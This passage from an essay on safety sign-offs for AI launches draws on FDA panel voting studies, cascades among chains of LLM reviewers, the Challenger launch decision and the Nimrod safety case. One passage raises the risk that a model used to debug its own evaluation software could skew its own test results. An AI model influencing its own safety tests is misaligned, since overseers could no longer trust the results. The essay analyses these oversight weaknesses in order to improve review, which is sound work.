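The percentages are better under simultaneous voting in every row, but the comparison is unfair because problems had much longer to appear with a drug approved in 2000 than with one approved in 2015. The hazard ratios correct for this by comparing how quickly problems appeared while each drug was under observation. A ratio below 1 means that they appeared more slowly after the switch. Only the result for first boxed warnings remains statistically significant. The estimate for stronger warnings is above 1, but it is very imprecise.

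A hazard ratio of 0.06 implies a fall of about 94%, which seems too large to come from a change in voting procedure alone. The estimate also rests on just 20 warnings. The FDA gave boxed warnings at approval to 27 of the 70 earlier drugs (39%) and 77 of the 145 later ones (53%). This increase would fit the researchers' belief that the panels became better at identifying risks before approval. But the FDA may just have become more willing to issue a warning at the start, leaving fewer drugs that could receive their first one later.

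All the committees switched on the same day, so no group kept the old procedure to serve as a comparison. The FDA was also tightening its rules on members' conflicts of interest during this period. In September 2007, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act gave the agency new powers to require safety label changes for drugs already on sale. Either change could have affected which risks came to light and when.

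The main findings held when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the switch, compared meetings with the same chair, or used meetings where at least three-quarters of the members had served both before and after the switch. These checks make it less likely that a slow trend or a change of members explains the findings, but they do less to rule out something else that happened at about the same time as the switch.

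The panels recommended 67% of the drugs they considered before the switch and 72% afterwards, a difference small enough to be chance, so greater caution is a poor explanation for the fall in later problems. However, nobody can count the good drugs that panels wrongly rejected, because those drugs rarely reached the market.

The evidence that simultaneous voting led to safer drugs is therefore encouraging but weak. The fall in unanimity is much better established.

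### Late speakers and other rules

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* (Broniatowski and Magee, 2013) examined meetings of the FDA's panel for heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005 at which the panel had split. Members who spoke later were significantly more likely to be in the minority, and the same was true, less strongly, of members who voted later in sequential votes. This is the opposite of what we would expect if members tended to follow earlier votes.

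These findings conflict less than they first appear to. Broniatowski and Magee left out unanimous votes, so their data exclude any panel on which everyone followed the first two speakers, which would be the most complete form of herding. In the remaining meetings, at least one member had resisted the majority, and herding theory does not require that person to have spoken early. Newham and Midjord also estimate that about half of members take no account of earlier votes.

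Speaking order may also matter because someone who raises a concern early has the rest of the meeting to persuade others, while someone who raises it last may find that colleagues have already made up their minds. Broniatowski and Magee found the same pattern when the members voted simultaneously, which suggests that simultaneous voting does not remove the effect of discussion order. Their sample also includes some simultaneous votes that this panel held before the general switch in 2007, so the "before" period in the larger studies may not be entirely sequential. If so, those studies would tend to understate the effect of the switch.

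In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) used transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to estimate how panel members learned from the answers that FDA staff and manufacturers gave to their questions. They then simulated the effects of other changes to the panels: less time for discussion, different rules for ending it, or different members.

Cutting the time for discussion generally made recommendations much less accurate. Canen and Iaryczower estimated that most committees behaved as though everyone had to agree before discussion could end, which makes it hard to silence a dissenter. Relaxing this to a simple or two-thirds majority helped some committees and harmed others, as did replacing the members with government scientists or people from leading research institutions.

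This evidence doesn't compare sequential with simultaneous voting, since nearly all the meetings took place after the switch. The model also assumes that members have no private information, which rules out an information cascade. It does support the idea that a panel's discussion is worth more than the votes alone suggest. A voting rule that encourages members to question one another could therefore be useful even if few of them would have copied another member's vote.

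Canen and Iaryczower also find that better information sometimes isn't enough to produce good recommendations. They estimate that seven of the fifteen committees had a more than 80% chance of making a correct recommendation, while four had a less than 50% chance. The poor results in those four came almost entirely from how members weighed the two possible mistakes, not from weaker evidence. A launch panel whose members all worry far more about delay than about harm could make bad decisions under any voting procedure.

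### From drug panels to launch reviews

Drug panels resemble launch reviews in some important ways. Specialists with different backgrounds have to decide whether a product is safe enough, using tests that may not predict what happens once the public has it. Much of the evidence comes from the organisation that wants to release the product. Nobody can be sure of the right answer at the time, but serious mistakes sometimes become visible later.

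Panel members come from outside the FDA, and most return to other jobs after the meeting, whereas company reviewers work for the organisation whose product they are judging and will see one another again the next day. The *Management Science* researchers point out that people may have more to lose by disagreeing in a permanent organisation. They suggest that this could make a procedure that draws out different views more valuable there. It could equally make the procedure less effective, if people who vote simultaneously still know what their manager wants.

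Company reviewers may also know their colleagues better. In the transcripts, panels whose members had attended more meetings together had broader discussions, and Newham and Midjord found that regular members were less likely to follow others. Working together might therefore make members of a standing review group more independent, at least where they don't depend on one another for promotion.

FDA panel members vote as equals after discussing the same material, whereas in the AI companies' published procedures the final reviewer often receives a recommendation or report that other people have already completed. The estimate that 9% of votes were herded comes from votes among equals, so it is weak evidence of how often a chief executive accepts a safety team's conclusion.

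The FDA's own decisions are a closer parallel, because the agency makes the final choice after receiving the panel's recommendation. According to figures in the *Management Science* study, it followed 81.8% of the recommendations that a majority of members supported and 97.4% of the unanimous ones. These figures don't prove deference, because FDA staff have examined the same drug themselves and a unanimous panel probably had an easier case. But if the agency gives extra weight to unanimity, it will put too much confidence in a vote that members reached partly by following one another. An AI company's final reviewer could make the same mistake with a recommendation that has no recorded disagreement.

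### AI models judging one after another

An AI company could also use AI models to do some of the reviewing. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how such reviewers behave when each can see the earlier judgements. They generated 5,760 artificial loan applications and gave them to a chain of four AI agents acting as a regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. Each agent read the application along with the earlier agents' decisions, reasons and levels of confidence, and the last agent made the final decision.

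Agents running on the larger models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Agents running on a much smaller model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that more capable models make cascades worse.

The agreement figure is weaker evidence of a cascade than it looks. The four agents in each chain were copies of the same model, and each read the full application. They had none of the private findings that cascade theory assumes, and could have agreed because they interpreted the evidence in the same way. A cleaner experiment would give each model its own piece of evidence, with a known reliability, before showing it the other models' decisions. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses this design for medical, legal and investment decisions.

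Changing the order of the agents gives stronger evidence of influence. With Llama 3.1 70B, one of the larger models, the share of loans approved ranged from 71.5% to 93.2% depending on the order, although the applications and the four roles stayed the same. Approval was lowest when the risk manager went first. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B was even more sensitive to order, with approvals ranging from 36.4% to 95.4%.

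Asking the agents to judge independently removed the effect of order but did not always produce better decisions, because independent reviews are of little use if whoever combines them approves almost everything. In this arrangement, another AI agent combined the four opinions into a verdict. The small model approved about 98% of all applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores. The larger model still distinguished between applicants, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

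The experiment used only three models, all released in 2024, and a task with a fixed formula for judging risk. A more recent study, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the claim that greater capability makes the problem worse. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents chose unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. Some could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

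Every model's recommendations moved away from its independent ones when it saw the counts. On average, the shift was about nine times as large as among people in an earlier experiment, or four times as large when the songs were also listed in order of popularity. These comparisons are rough because the people had listened to real songs and chosen which to download. The more capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the songs were ranked by popularity.

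The two studies tested different kinds of influence. In the loan experiment, agents read detailed reasons from earlier agents, and a stronger model may write reasons that are harder to dismiss. In the song experiment, agents saw only counts, and there was no correct answer. Neither study had a model examine another AI system for dangerous behaviour. The studies are a good reason to test a chain of AI reviewers in more than one order before relying on it, but they don't provide an error rate for launch reviews.

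### When everyone sees the same AI verdict

Human reviewers might all receive the same AI assessment before giving their verdicts. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled a similar situation in which social media users see an AI label on a news story as well as earlier users' judgements. They proved that if the AI is at least as accurate as each user's own impression, every perfectly rational user will follow the AI from the start. The result assumes that true and false stories are equally likely, that everyone knows how accurate the AI and the users are, and that their errors are independent.

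Suppose that in a launch review the AI is right 75% of the time and each reviewer's own finding is right 70% of the time. The AI judges the model safe, but the first reviewer's finding is unfavourable. The odds that the model is safe are then 3/1 × 3/7, or 9:7, so the reviewer approves. The cascade therefore starts with the first reviewer, and none of the reviewers' findings affects the outcome, however many people sign off.

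Each reviewer is right to follow the AI, but the group would do better if they gave it less weight. If they all followed it, they would be right 75% of the time. If five reviewers treated the AI as slightly less reliable than their own findings and the last verdict decided the matter, they would be right about 81% of the time. They would overturn some correct AI verdicts but correct more wrong ones.

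Under Lu and colleagues' formula, following the AI is the better policy for a long chain of such reviewers only when the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time. This threshold rises if missing an AI mistake is worse than overturning a correct verdict, reaching 98% if it is ten times worse.

People followed the AI less readily than the theorem predicts. Lu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with 480 groups, in which 11 people took turns to judge whether a news story was true. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's first impressions about 51.5% of the time, so fully rational participants would always have followed the AI. Instead, the average person gave the AI about half as much weight as their own impression. This resembles Weizsäcker's finding that people rely too much on their own evidence.

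Participants varied widely around this average. About 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, about 46% gave it much less, and the rest did not clearly fit either group. The AI's verdict counted for about as much as 3.5 earlier participants' judgements when people saw it after forming an impression, and about 6.1 when they saw it before forming one.

These were members of the public judging news stories, and their own impressions were barely more accurate than guesses. A specialist who has spent a week testing a model has much better reason to rely on their own finding. But a final reviewer who has done no tests may have little evidence with which to challenge an AI assessment, particularly if the safety team has already accepted it.

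Lu and colleagues also simulated giving each person a separate AI prediction instead of showing everyone the same one. With an AI that was right 85% of the time and a mixture of sceptical and trusting users, this raised the accuracy of the final consensus from 85% to 99%. But the simulation used groups of 60 people and predictions whose errors were independent. Several copies of one model given the same test results would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a company would gain much less by counting them as separate opinions.

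## How commitments and deadlines push a launch forward

Organisational momentum can affect a single person's decision, whereas an information cascade requires several reviewers who can see one another's verdicts. An executive who has read every test result may approve a model in June that they would have rejected in March, because stopping the launch has become more expensive.

Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would do 20 times as much harm as postponing the launch, and that postponing does the same harm whether or not the model is unsafe. The executive should then postpone if the chance that the model is unsafe is above 5%. If the company then announces a date and signs up customers, and this triples the harm of postponing, the threshold rises to 15%. A model with a 10% chance of being unsafe would have been postponed before the announcement but is approved after it, on the same evidence.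 The loss ratio, which is the harm of approving an unsafe model divided by the harm of blocking a safe one, has fallen from 20 to just under 7.

These figures are illustrative, and the executive in the example has not reasoned badly. If a postponement really would do three times as much damage, that is a reason to accept somewhat more risk. But companies tend to give some losses too much weight. Money already spent should not count at all, because it is gone whatever the company decides. An unsafe model may mostly hurt people outside the company, and their losses are easier to overlook than the damage from a missed date, which falls mostly on the company. The company also caused much of the damage from delay itself by making promises before it had finished testing, and it should have considered that damage in March, before anyone announced a date.

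Continuing a project can also be sensible when it looks stubborn. If a company has spent $90 million of a $100 million budget and the project's expected benefit falls from $120 million to $50 million, the company should finish it, because the remaining $10 million still buys $50 million of benefit. It would not start the same project today for $100 million. A company with a trained AI model is often in this position, because it has spent most of the money by the time the safety results arrive. However, a low remaining cost does not reduce the harm that an unsafe model could cause.

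Momentum can build up in several ways during an AI launch:

| Source of momentum | What starts it | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Announced date | A promise to customers, investors or the press | In the last days before the date |
| Spending that the company cannot recover | The first large outlay, usually on training | When a bad result arrives and someone must decide whether to continue |
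| Dependent teams and customers | Other people plan their work around the model | Once they can no longer switch easily to something else |
| Squeezed testing time | An earlier stage overruns but launch day stays fixed | During the last checks |
| Reversed burden of proof | Staff begin to treat the launch as settled | In the final meeting, if the evidence is incomplete |
| Accepted exceptions | A known fault passes once without causing harm | At later launches, when staff treat the exception as normal |

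### Whether people persist because they chose the project

Escalation of commitment means continuing or enlarging a course of action because of what has already gone into it. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the classic experiment, in which 240 business students each played a manager at a struggling company. Some students chose whether to put $10 million into consumer or industrial products, while others were told that somebody else had already chosen. They all then saw five years of results, in which the chosen products had done either well or badly, and divided a further $20 million between the two. Students put far more into failing products if they had made the first choice themselves. One explanation is that people keep investing to justify their earlier decision.

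Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) gave Staw's scenario in Polish to 365 people. Participants put more money into products that had done well, and having chosen a product themselves made no detectable difference. The interaction that would indicate escalation was not statistically significant (p = 0.70).

However, Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first choice in writing. They omitted it because writing a justification also helps people remember the information. The omission could matter a good deal if escalation comes from a need to defend an earlier decision. The step also resembles what happens in companies, where people usually have to explain a large investment before they make it.

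Other results are mixed too. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, used the version of Staw's experiment with personal responsibility and bad results, and observed no escalation. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek found little evidence of escalation in seven comparisons involving advertising and product design. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists two attempts in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the failed Polish replication and a 2022 study with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw from a preregistered replication, in which the researchers fixed their plan in advance.

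Martens and Orzen (2021) used the standard methods of experimental economics in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*. Their participants did react differently to bad news when it involved a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves. Personal responsibility may therefore matter in some circumstances, but Staw's experiment is not strong evidence that executives generally keep investing in failing projects.

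The question still matters for sign-offs because the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, who normally give or share final approval, have presumably also approved the spending on the model. That puts them in the position of the students who made the first choice. A final reviewer who had no part in the spending decision would at least not have to defend it.

### How a fixed date weakens the last tests

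An announced date creates pressure to launch on time, even if nobody is attached to the money already spent, because outsiders can see a delay that they would not have known about otherwise. Customers and other teams also make plans that depend on the date, and each plan makes it harder to move. For example, a software firm might retire a product that uses the old model, and would then have good reason to complain about a late change.

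If training overruns and the launch date stays fixed, the lost time usually comes out of the remaining work, which tends to be testing. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that appears in one conversation in every 1,000. Testers who run 3,000 independent conversations have a 95% chance of seeing it. With 1,000 conversations the chance falls to 63%, and with 500 it falls to 39%. Whichever number they run, testers who see no fault can truthfully report that they found no failures. A final reviewer who reads only that statement would miss how much the shorter testing had weakened the evidence. Some of the recorded AI launches discussed later involved compressed testing.

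### The evening before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, past the pair of rubber seals, called O-rings, that were meant to keep it in. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the decision to launch from documents and testimony.

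NASA reviewed each flight at four levels. Contractors certified their own equipment at level IV, and NASA project managers checked it at level III. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, reviewed it at level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, gave the final approval at level I. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, which managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw at level III. The level I review took place on 15 January. Its paperwork was several inches thick and did not mention any problem with the O-rings.

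On 27 January, NASA called off that day's launch because of strong crosswinds and aimed for 9:38 the next morning. That afternoon, Thiokol engineers in Utah heard that the night would be very cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

At about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol and NASA staff in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a teleconference. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, explained that cold would harden the O-rings and make them slower to seal the joint. He compared it to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. The coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), had let the most soot past the main seal. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below that temperature.

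The engineers' evidence was incomplete. Soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly, when asked to quantify his concern, said he could not. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the O-rings sprang back. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the engineers' conclusion. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

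Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He told the Commission that, under a 53°F limit, NASA might have had to wait until April. He could not remember when he had made the point about April, and he doubted that the people in Utah had heard it.

Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, at first supported his engineers. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but the discussion took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through their objections again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they felt they were getting nowhere. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, said the company needed to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.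 Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then agreed to recommend the launch.

The managers did have technical reasons. In earlier tests, an O-ring with a large piece cut out of it had still sealed, and they believed that the second O-ring would hold if the first one failed. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. But Boisjoly's main concern was that a cold seal would move too slowly, and tests on damaged seals did not settle that.

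Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call had ended. The NASA managers told him the decision was not his concern.

### What the senior officials did not know

Reinartz decided not to take the matter to level II. Around midnight, he and Mulloy warned Aldrich by telephone that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the argument about the seals. At 5 a.m., Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and had resolved it. Lucas saw Kilminster's fax recommending launch and understood that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. He was outside the formal launch chain and did not pass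 the information on.

Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Commission concluded that NASA would very probably not have launched if the people making the decision had known all the facts. The launch director agreed, though it is easier to be sure of this after an accident.

At the top of NASA, the problem was missing information. Moore never received the warning, so he could not have been pressured into ignoring it. The four Thiokol managers are a better example of momentum, because they had heard their engineers' full case and reversed their recommendation anyway.

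NASA had stopped a launch for crosswinds only hours earlier, so the date could change. But the launch rules set no limit on joint temperature, so anyone worried about the O-rings had to persuade the managers to accept a new limit that night. A written limit that blocked the launch would have spared the engineers that argument, although managers can also waive limits, as the history of the seals shows.

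### Who has to prove what

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he had not noticed the change until days later. Boisjoly had the same impression and also said it was the opposite of a normal readiness review.

Changing who has the burden of proof can decide whether a system launches, even if nobody changes their mind about the risk. Suppose everyone in a meeting thinks there is a 30% chance that a system is unsafe. The launch is blocked if its supporters must show that the system is safe, but goes ahead if its opponents must show that it is unsafe, because a 30% chance is not enough to show either.

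Objectors cannot prove that a launch will fail when a fault only makes failure more likely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five seals had not failed. If Boisjoly had "proved" beforehand that the cold would make them all fail, he would have been wrong. He could at most have shown that the chance of failure was higher, and he did not have the data to say by how much.

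The formal procedure does not prevent such a reversal. NASA required contractors to certify that their equipment was ready, but Thiokol still reversed its position in conversation. The AI companies' published rules similarly require someone to find the remaining risk acceptable. Checks that only inform a launch decision are particularly vulnerable, because a tester who is uneasy but can't point to a failed threshold has to persuade someone to stop.

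### How an exception becomes normal

The O-ring problem was years old by the time of the launch. NASA had classed the seals as "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after finding erosion on a second seal in a nozzle joint, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. Mulloy waived this constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger. The Commission found that Moore, Aldrich and the launch director did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

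Changes in record-keeping hid the problem further. Aldrich searched the files after the accident and found that an earlier review had discussed O-ring erosion in some detail. Later reviews referred back to that discussion and eventually recorded only that erosion had recurred and was not a concern. The booster project no longer classed erosion as an anomaly, so its staff did not have to log each new case or report it to level II. The Commission concluded that managers failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

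The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People notice a departure from the design, decide it is tolerable, and see no harm follow. They then judge the next departure against the last one they accepted instead of the original design.

A safe outcome is usually only weak evidence of safety. According to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an online opinion piece, Feynman found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The chance of completing 24 flights without a loss was 79% if the engineers were right (0.99^24) and over 99.9% if the managers were. The 24 successes that Mulloy mentioned should have shifted the odds towards the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3. They were even weaker evidence about a launch in colder weather than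 any before it.

### Whether the managers knew they were taking a risk

Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers followed the normal rules of an organisation that had gradually come to accept eroded seals, and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Mulloy's testimony fits her account well. He said that the launch had violated no launch criterion and needed no waiver, and that the seals were a level III issue that his level had resolved. Hardy said that the teleconference was much like many earlier discussions of whether a shuttle was ready to fly. The Commission found that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers appeared to believe that the erosion was critical.

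On the other reading, managers knew they were overriding a serious warning and gave way to pressure. The Commission leaned towards this reading in its account of the evening before the launch, concluding that Thiokol's management had reversed its recommendation at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". It also devoted a chapter of its report to "Pressures on the System". Boisjoly thought his managers were under a lot of pressure to launch, although Mason said the NASA managers' remarks had made little difference to him.

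Vaughan's explanation seems stronger for the years before the accident, since six consecutive waivers look more like a routine than a series of deliberate gambles. Customer pressure better explains why Thiokol reversed its advice within about half an hour. Either explanation could be true even if the managers did not expect to lose the shuttle.

The right remedy depends on which reading is correct. If the managers knew the risk and gave way, it might help to protect people who object and to move the decision away from whoever has to keep the customer happy. If they had come to see the risk as normal, they would have felt little need to object, and it would be more useful to have somebody compare the current evidence with the original design requirements, without relying on what earlier reviews had accepted.

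### How far the comparison with AI evaluation holds

The opinion piece argues that AI companies are repeating NASA's mistakes. Its main example is that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug some of the software for evaluating that same model. If the model were untrustworthy, it could have influenced its own test results. Anthropic acknowledged this risk in the system card, the document it published with the model. The piece compares this to NASA's O-rings, as a known problem that staff wrote down and then accepted.

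Parts of this comparison hold. Both NASA and the AI companies had to judge incomplete evidence while under pressure to launch. The argument about past successes also applies to AI, because a run of releases without a disaster cannot rule out a rare but serious fault. Past successes may be even weaker evidence of safety for AI models than they were for the shuttle, because a new model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, while the shuttle used the same basic joint on flight after flight.

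Other parts of the comparison with Challenger do not hold. The piece says information about the O-rings flowed upwards, but the Commission found that the crucial warnings never reached levels I and II. Anthropic, by contrast, published the risk. The piece also identifies nothing in the Opus 4.6 case that resembles managers reversing their engineers' recommendation against a launch.

A company can run an AI model many thousands of times before release and then release it first to a small group of users, whereas NASA had to fly a whole shuttle to see how it performed in flight. A company may also be able to withdraw a model after a mistake (see the section on reversibility).

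Challenger is also a case people study because it ended in disaster. Mulloy told the Commission that project managers dealt with many problems that they never reported to Aldrich or Moore. Presumably most of those problems did no harm, and some of the managers' decisions to proceed were right. The accident shows in unusual detail how momentum can overcome a warning, but we cannot learn from it how often that happens or how many warnings are false alarms.

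## What a final reviewer gains or loses by objecting

When a reviewer wrongly blocks a launch, everyone in the company can see the delay and knows who caused it, but a wrong approval may never come to light. The fault may do no harm, or harm that nobody traces to the model, and if there is a public failure, the reviewer shares the blame with several other people who signed. A reviewer who rightly blocks an unsafe model also has little to show for it, because the accident never happens.

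Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. An unsafe model causes a public failure one time in four, and five people would share the blame equally. A reviewer who approves the launch would take, on average, 1% of the blame for a failure (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2), while one who blocks it would take all the blame for the delay. A reviewer who cared only about blame would therefore object only if the blame for a failure were more than 100 times as bad as the blame for a delay. The company bears the whole loss from a failure, which has a 5% chance of happening, so it should stop the launch if that loss would be more than 20 times the loss from the delay.

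These figures are illustrative. Most reviewers presumably care about users as well as themselves, and a chief executive would find it harder to share the blame than a member of a safety group would.

### Agreeing to protect a reputation

Reputational herding means agreeing with earlier verdicts to protect one's standing, rather than because they seem right. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows why managers might copy one another's investments and ignore substantial private information. Copying can be rational for managers who worry about their reputation in the job market, even though society loses what they knew. The paper also applies the idea to decisions within firms.

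In their model, nobody knows for certain which managers are able. Able managers see "a piece of the same truth" (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*, teaching slides), while the others see unrelated noise. Two able managers therefore tend to agree, even when an unpredictable event makes both of them wrong. If two managers disagree, at least one of them probably isn't able.

For example, suppose half of all launch reviewers are able. The able ones all reach the same finding, which is right 80% of the time, and the others might as well toss a coin. Two reviewers give verdicts in turn, and their managers take both verdicts at face value. The managers start with a 50% estimate that the second reviewer is able and revise it once they know whether the model was safe:

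| Second reviewer's verdict | Agreed with the first | Disagreed with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Turned out right | 65% | 53% |
| Turned out wrong | 46% | 13% |

If the second reviewer's finding contradicts the first verdict, the evidence is evenly balanced, so the two verdicts are equally likely to be right. The reviewer's average rating is about 56% after agreeing and 33% after disagreeing. If the managers realise that second reviewers always agree, they learn nothing from the agreement and the rating stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

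With the ratings in the table, a reviewer needs evidence strong enough to make them about 88% sure that the model is unsafe before objecting does more for their reputation than agreeing. This assumes that people later learn whether the model was unsafe. If the company blocks the model and never tests it further, the objector's rating stays at 33%, and objecting never does more for their reputation than agreeing.

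In an information cascade, a reviewer approves because earlier verdicts make the model look safe, whereas a reviewer protecting their reputation may approve a model they believe is probably unsafe. The able reviewers in the example all reach the same finding, but concern for reputation can produce herding even when reviewers' errors are independent. The argument is only theoretical, and nobody appears to have measured how often launch reviewers behave this way.

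### When standing apart pays

Concern for reputation can also make people less willing to follow others. In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, Levy (2004) finds that decision makers who care about their careers contradict other people's recommendations too often. Some choose not to consult advisers at all, even when advice is free.

If reviewers have some idea of how able they are, departing from the consensus can make them look able, because an able reviewer has more reason to trust their own finding. Dissent is most likely to help their reputation when the truth comes out soon afterwards and colleagues admire independent judgement. A red-team leader whose job is to find what others missed may be in this position.

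But a chief executive who wants to look decisive can stand apart by launching when the safety team recommends a delay. Levy also finds that advisers who care only about the outcome still bias their recommendations, because they expect the decision maker to use them badly. A safety team that expects to be overruled might overstate its concerns, giving the chief executive a reason to discount them next time.

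### Relying on other people's checks

A reviewer who doesn't care about reputation may still see little point in a careful check. Suppose 10% of candidate models are unsafe, two earlier checks each independently catch 70% of the unsafe ones, and safe models always pass. Then 0.9% of all candidates are unsafe and pass both checks (10% × 0.3 × 0.3), so a model that reaches the final reviewer has about a 1% chance of being unsafe.

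Say a careful final check also catches 70% of unsafe models, and the reviewer considers an unsafe launch 100 times as bad as the effort of checking. The harm the check prevents is then, on average, about 0.7 times the effort, so it hardly seems worthwhile. But if the earlier reviewers reasoned in the same way and did not check, the chance that the model is unsafe is still 10%, and the harm prevented is 7 times the effort. If only one of them checked, the chance is 3.2% and the harm prevented is about 2.3 times the effort.

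The final reviewer sees the same two approvals whether or not the earlier reviewers checked. If either both of them checked or neither did, the final check becomes worthwhile once the chance that neither did exceeds about 4%.

This reasoning can make a longer list of reviewers less safe. Suppose several reviewers each decide whether to check without knowing what the others will do. They all care about the harm as much as the final reviewer above, and they all check with the same probability. The results are:

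| Number of reviewers | Chance that each one checks | Unsafe models that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 100% | 9% |
| 3 | 89% | 5% |
| 5 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 28% | 12% |

Adding a second and third reviewer makes the launch safer. After that, each new reviewer gives the others more reason to relax, and ten reviewers catch fewer unsafe models than two. If the company required two of the ten to check and excused the other eight, 9% of unsafe models would get through instead of 12%.

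### Whether more safeguards make people less careful

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that this could make the sites less secure in three ways. One cause could defeat several safeguards together (common-mode error), each guard could leave the work to the others (social shirking), and people who felt better protected could take bigger risks (overcompensation).

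Before a launch, several reviewers might rely on the same faulty test or leave the careful reading to one another, and a company that has added a review stage might feel able to release a more dangerous model. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like spare machine parts that do not affect one another. He thought the problem arose almost anywhere people have safety-critical tasks.

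The evidence for Sagan's argument is mixed. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system as the number of guards grew. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that these effects follow from its assumptions, but not how strong they are among real guards.

Better evidence comes from Karau and Williams (1993), who pooled 78 studies and found that people generally put in less effort when working together than when working alone. The effect was weaker when others could judge each person's contribution, when the task mattered to the people doing it, and when they expected their colleagues to do badly. Launch reviewers mostly have tasks that matter, and some have to sign individually, so their effort may drop less than the average participant's. But they have little reason to expect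 their colleagues to do badly, so the third condition probably doesn't apply.

Hospital double-checks are a closer parallel to final safety sign-offs. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines to children. Where the rules required a second nurse to check a dose, one almost always did, but usually after learning the first nurse's answer. These checks were no better than single checks at preventing errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, but the study was observational, so those nurses may have been more careful anyway. The study still suggests that a second signature does little to prevent errors if the second person just confirms the first person's answer.

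### Three organisations and the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably reached a hot air pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and that the crew could not get to. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how the danger had remained despite a formal safety assessment only a few years earlier.

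That assessment was the Nimrod's safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, was to identify and assess the hazards. The Nimrod team at the Ministry of Defence was to manage this work and deal with the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

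The executive summary reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* states that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The hazard that most probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work, which in effect left them for somebody else to deal with.

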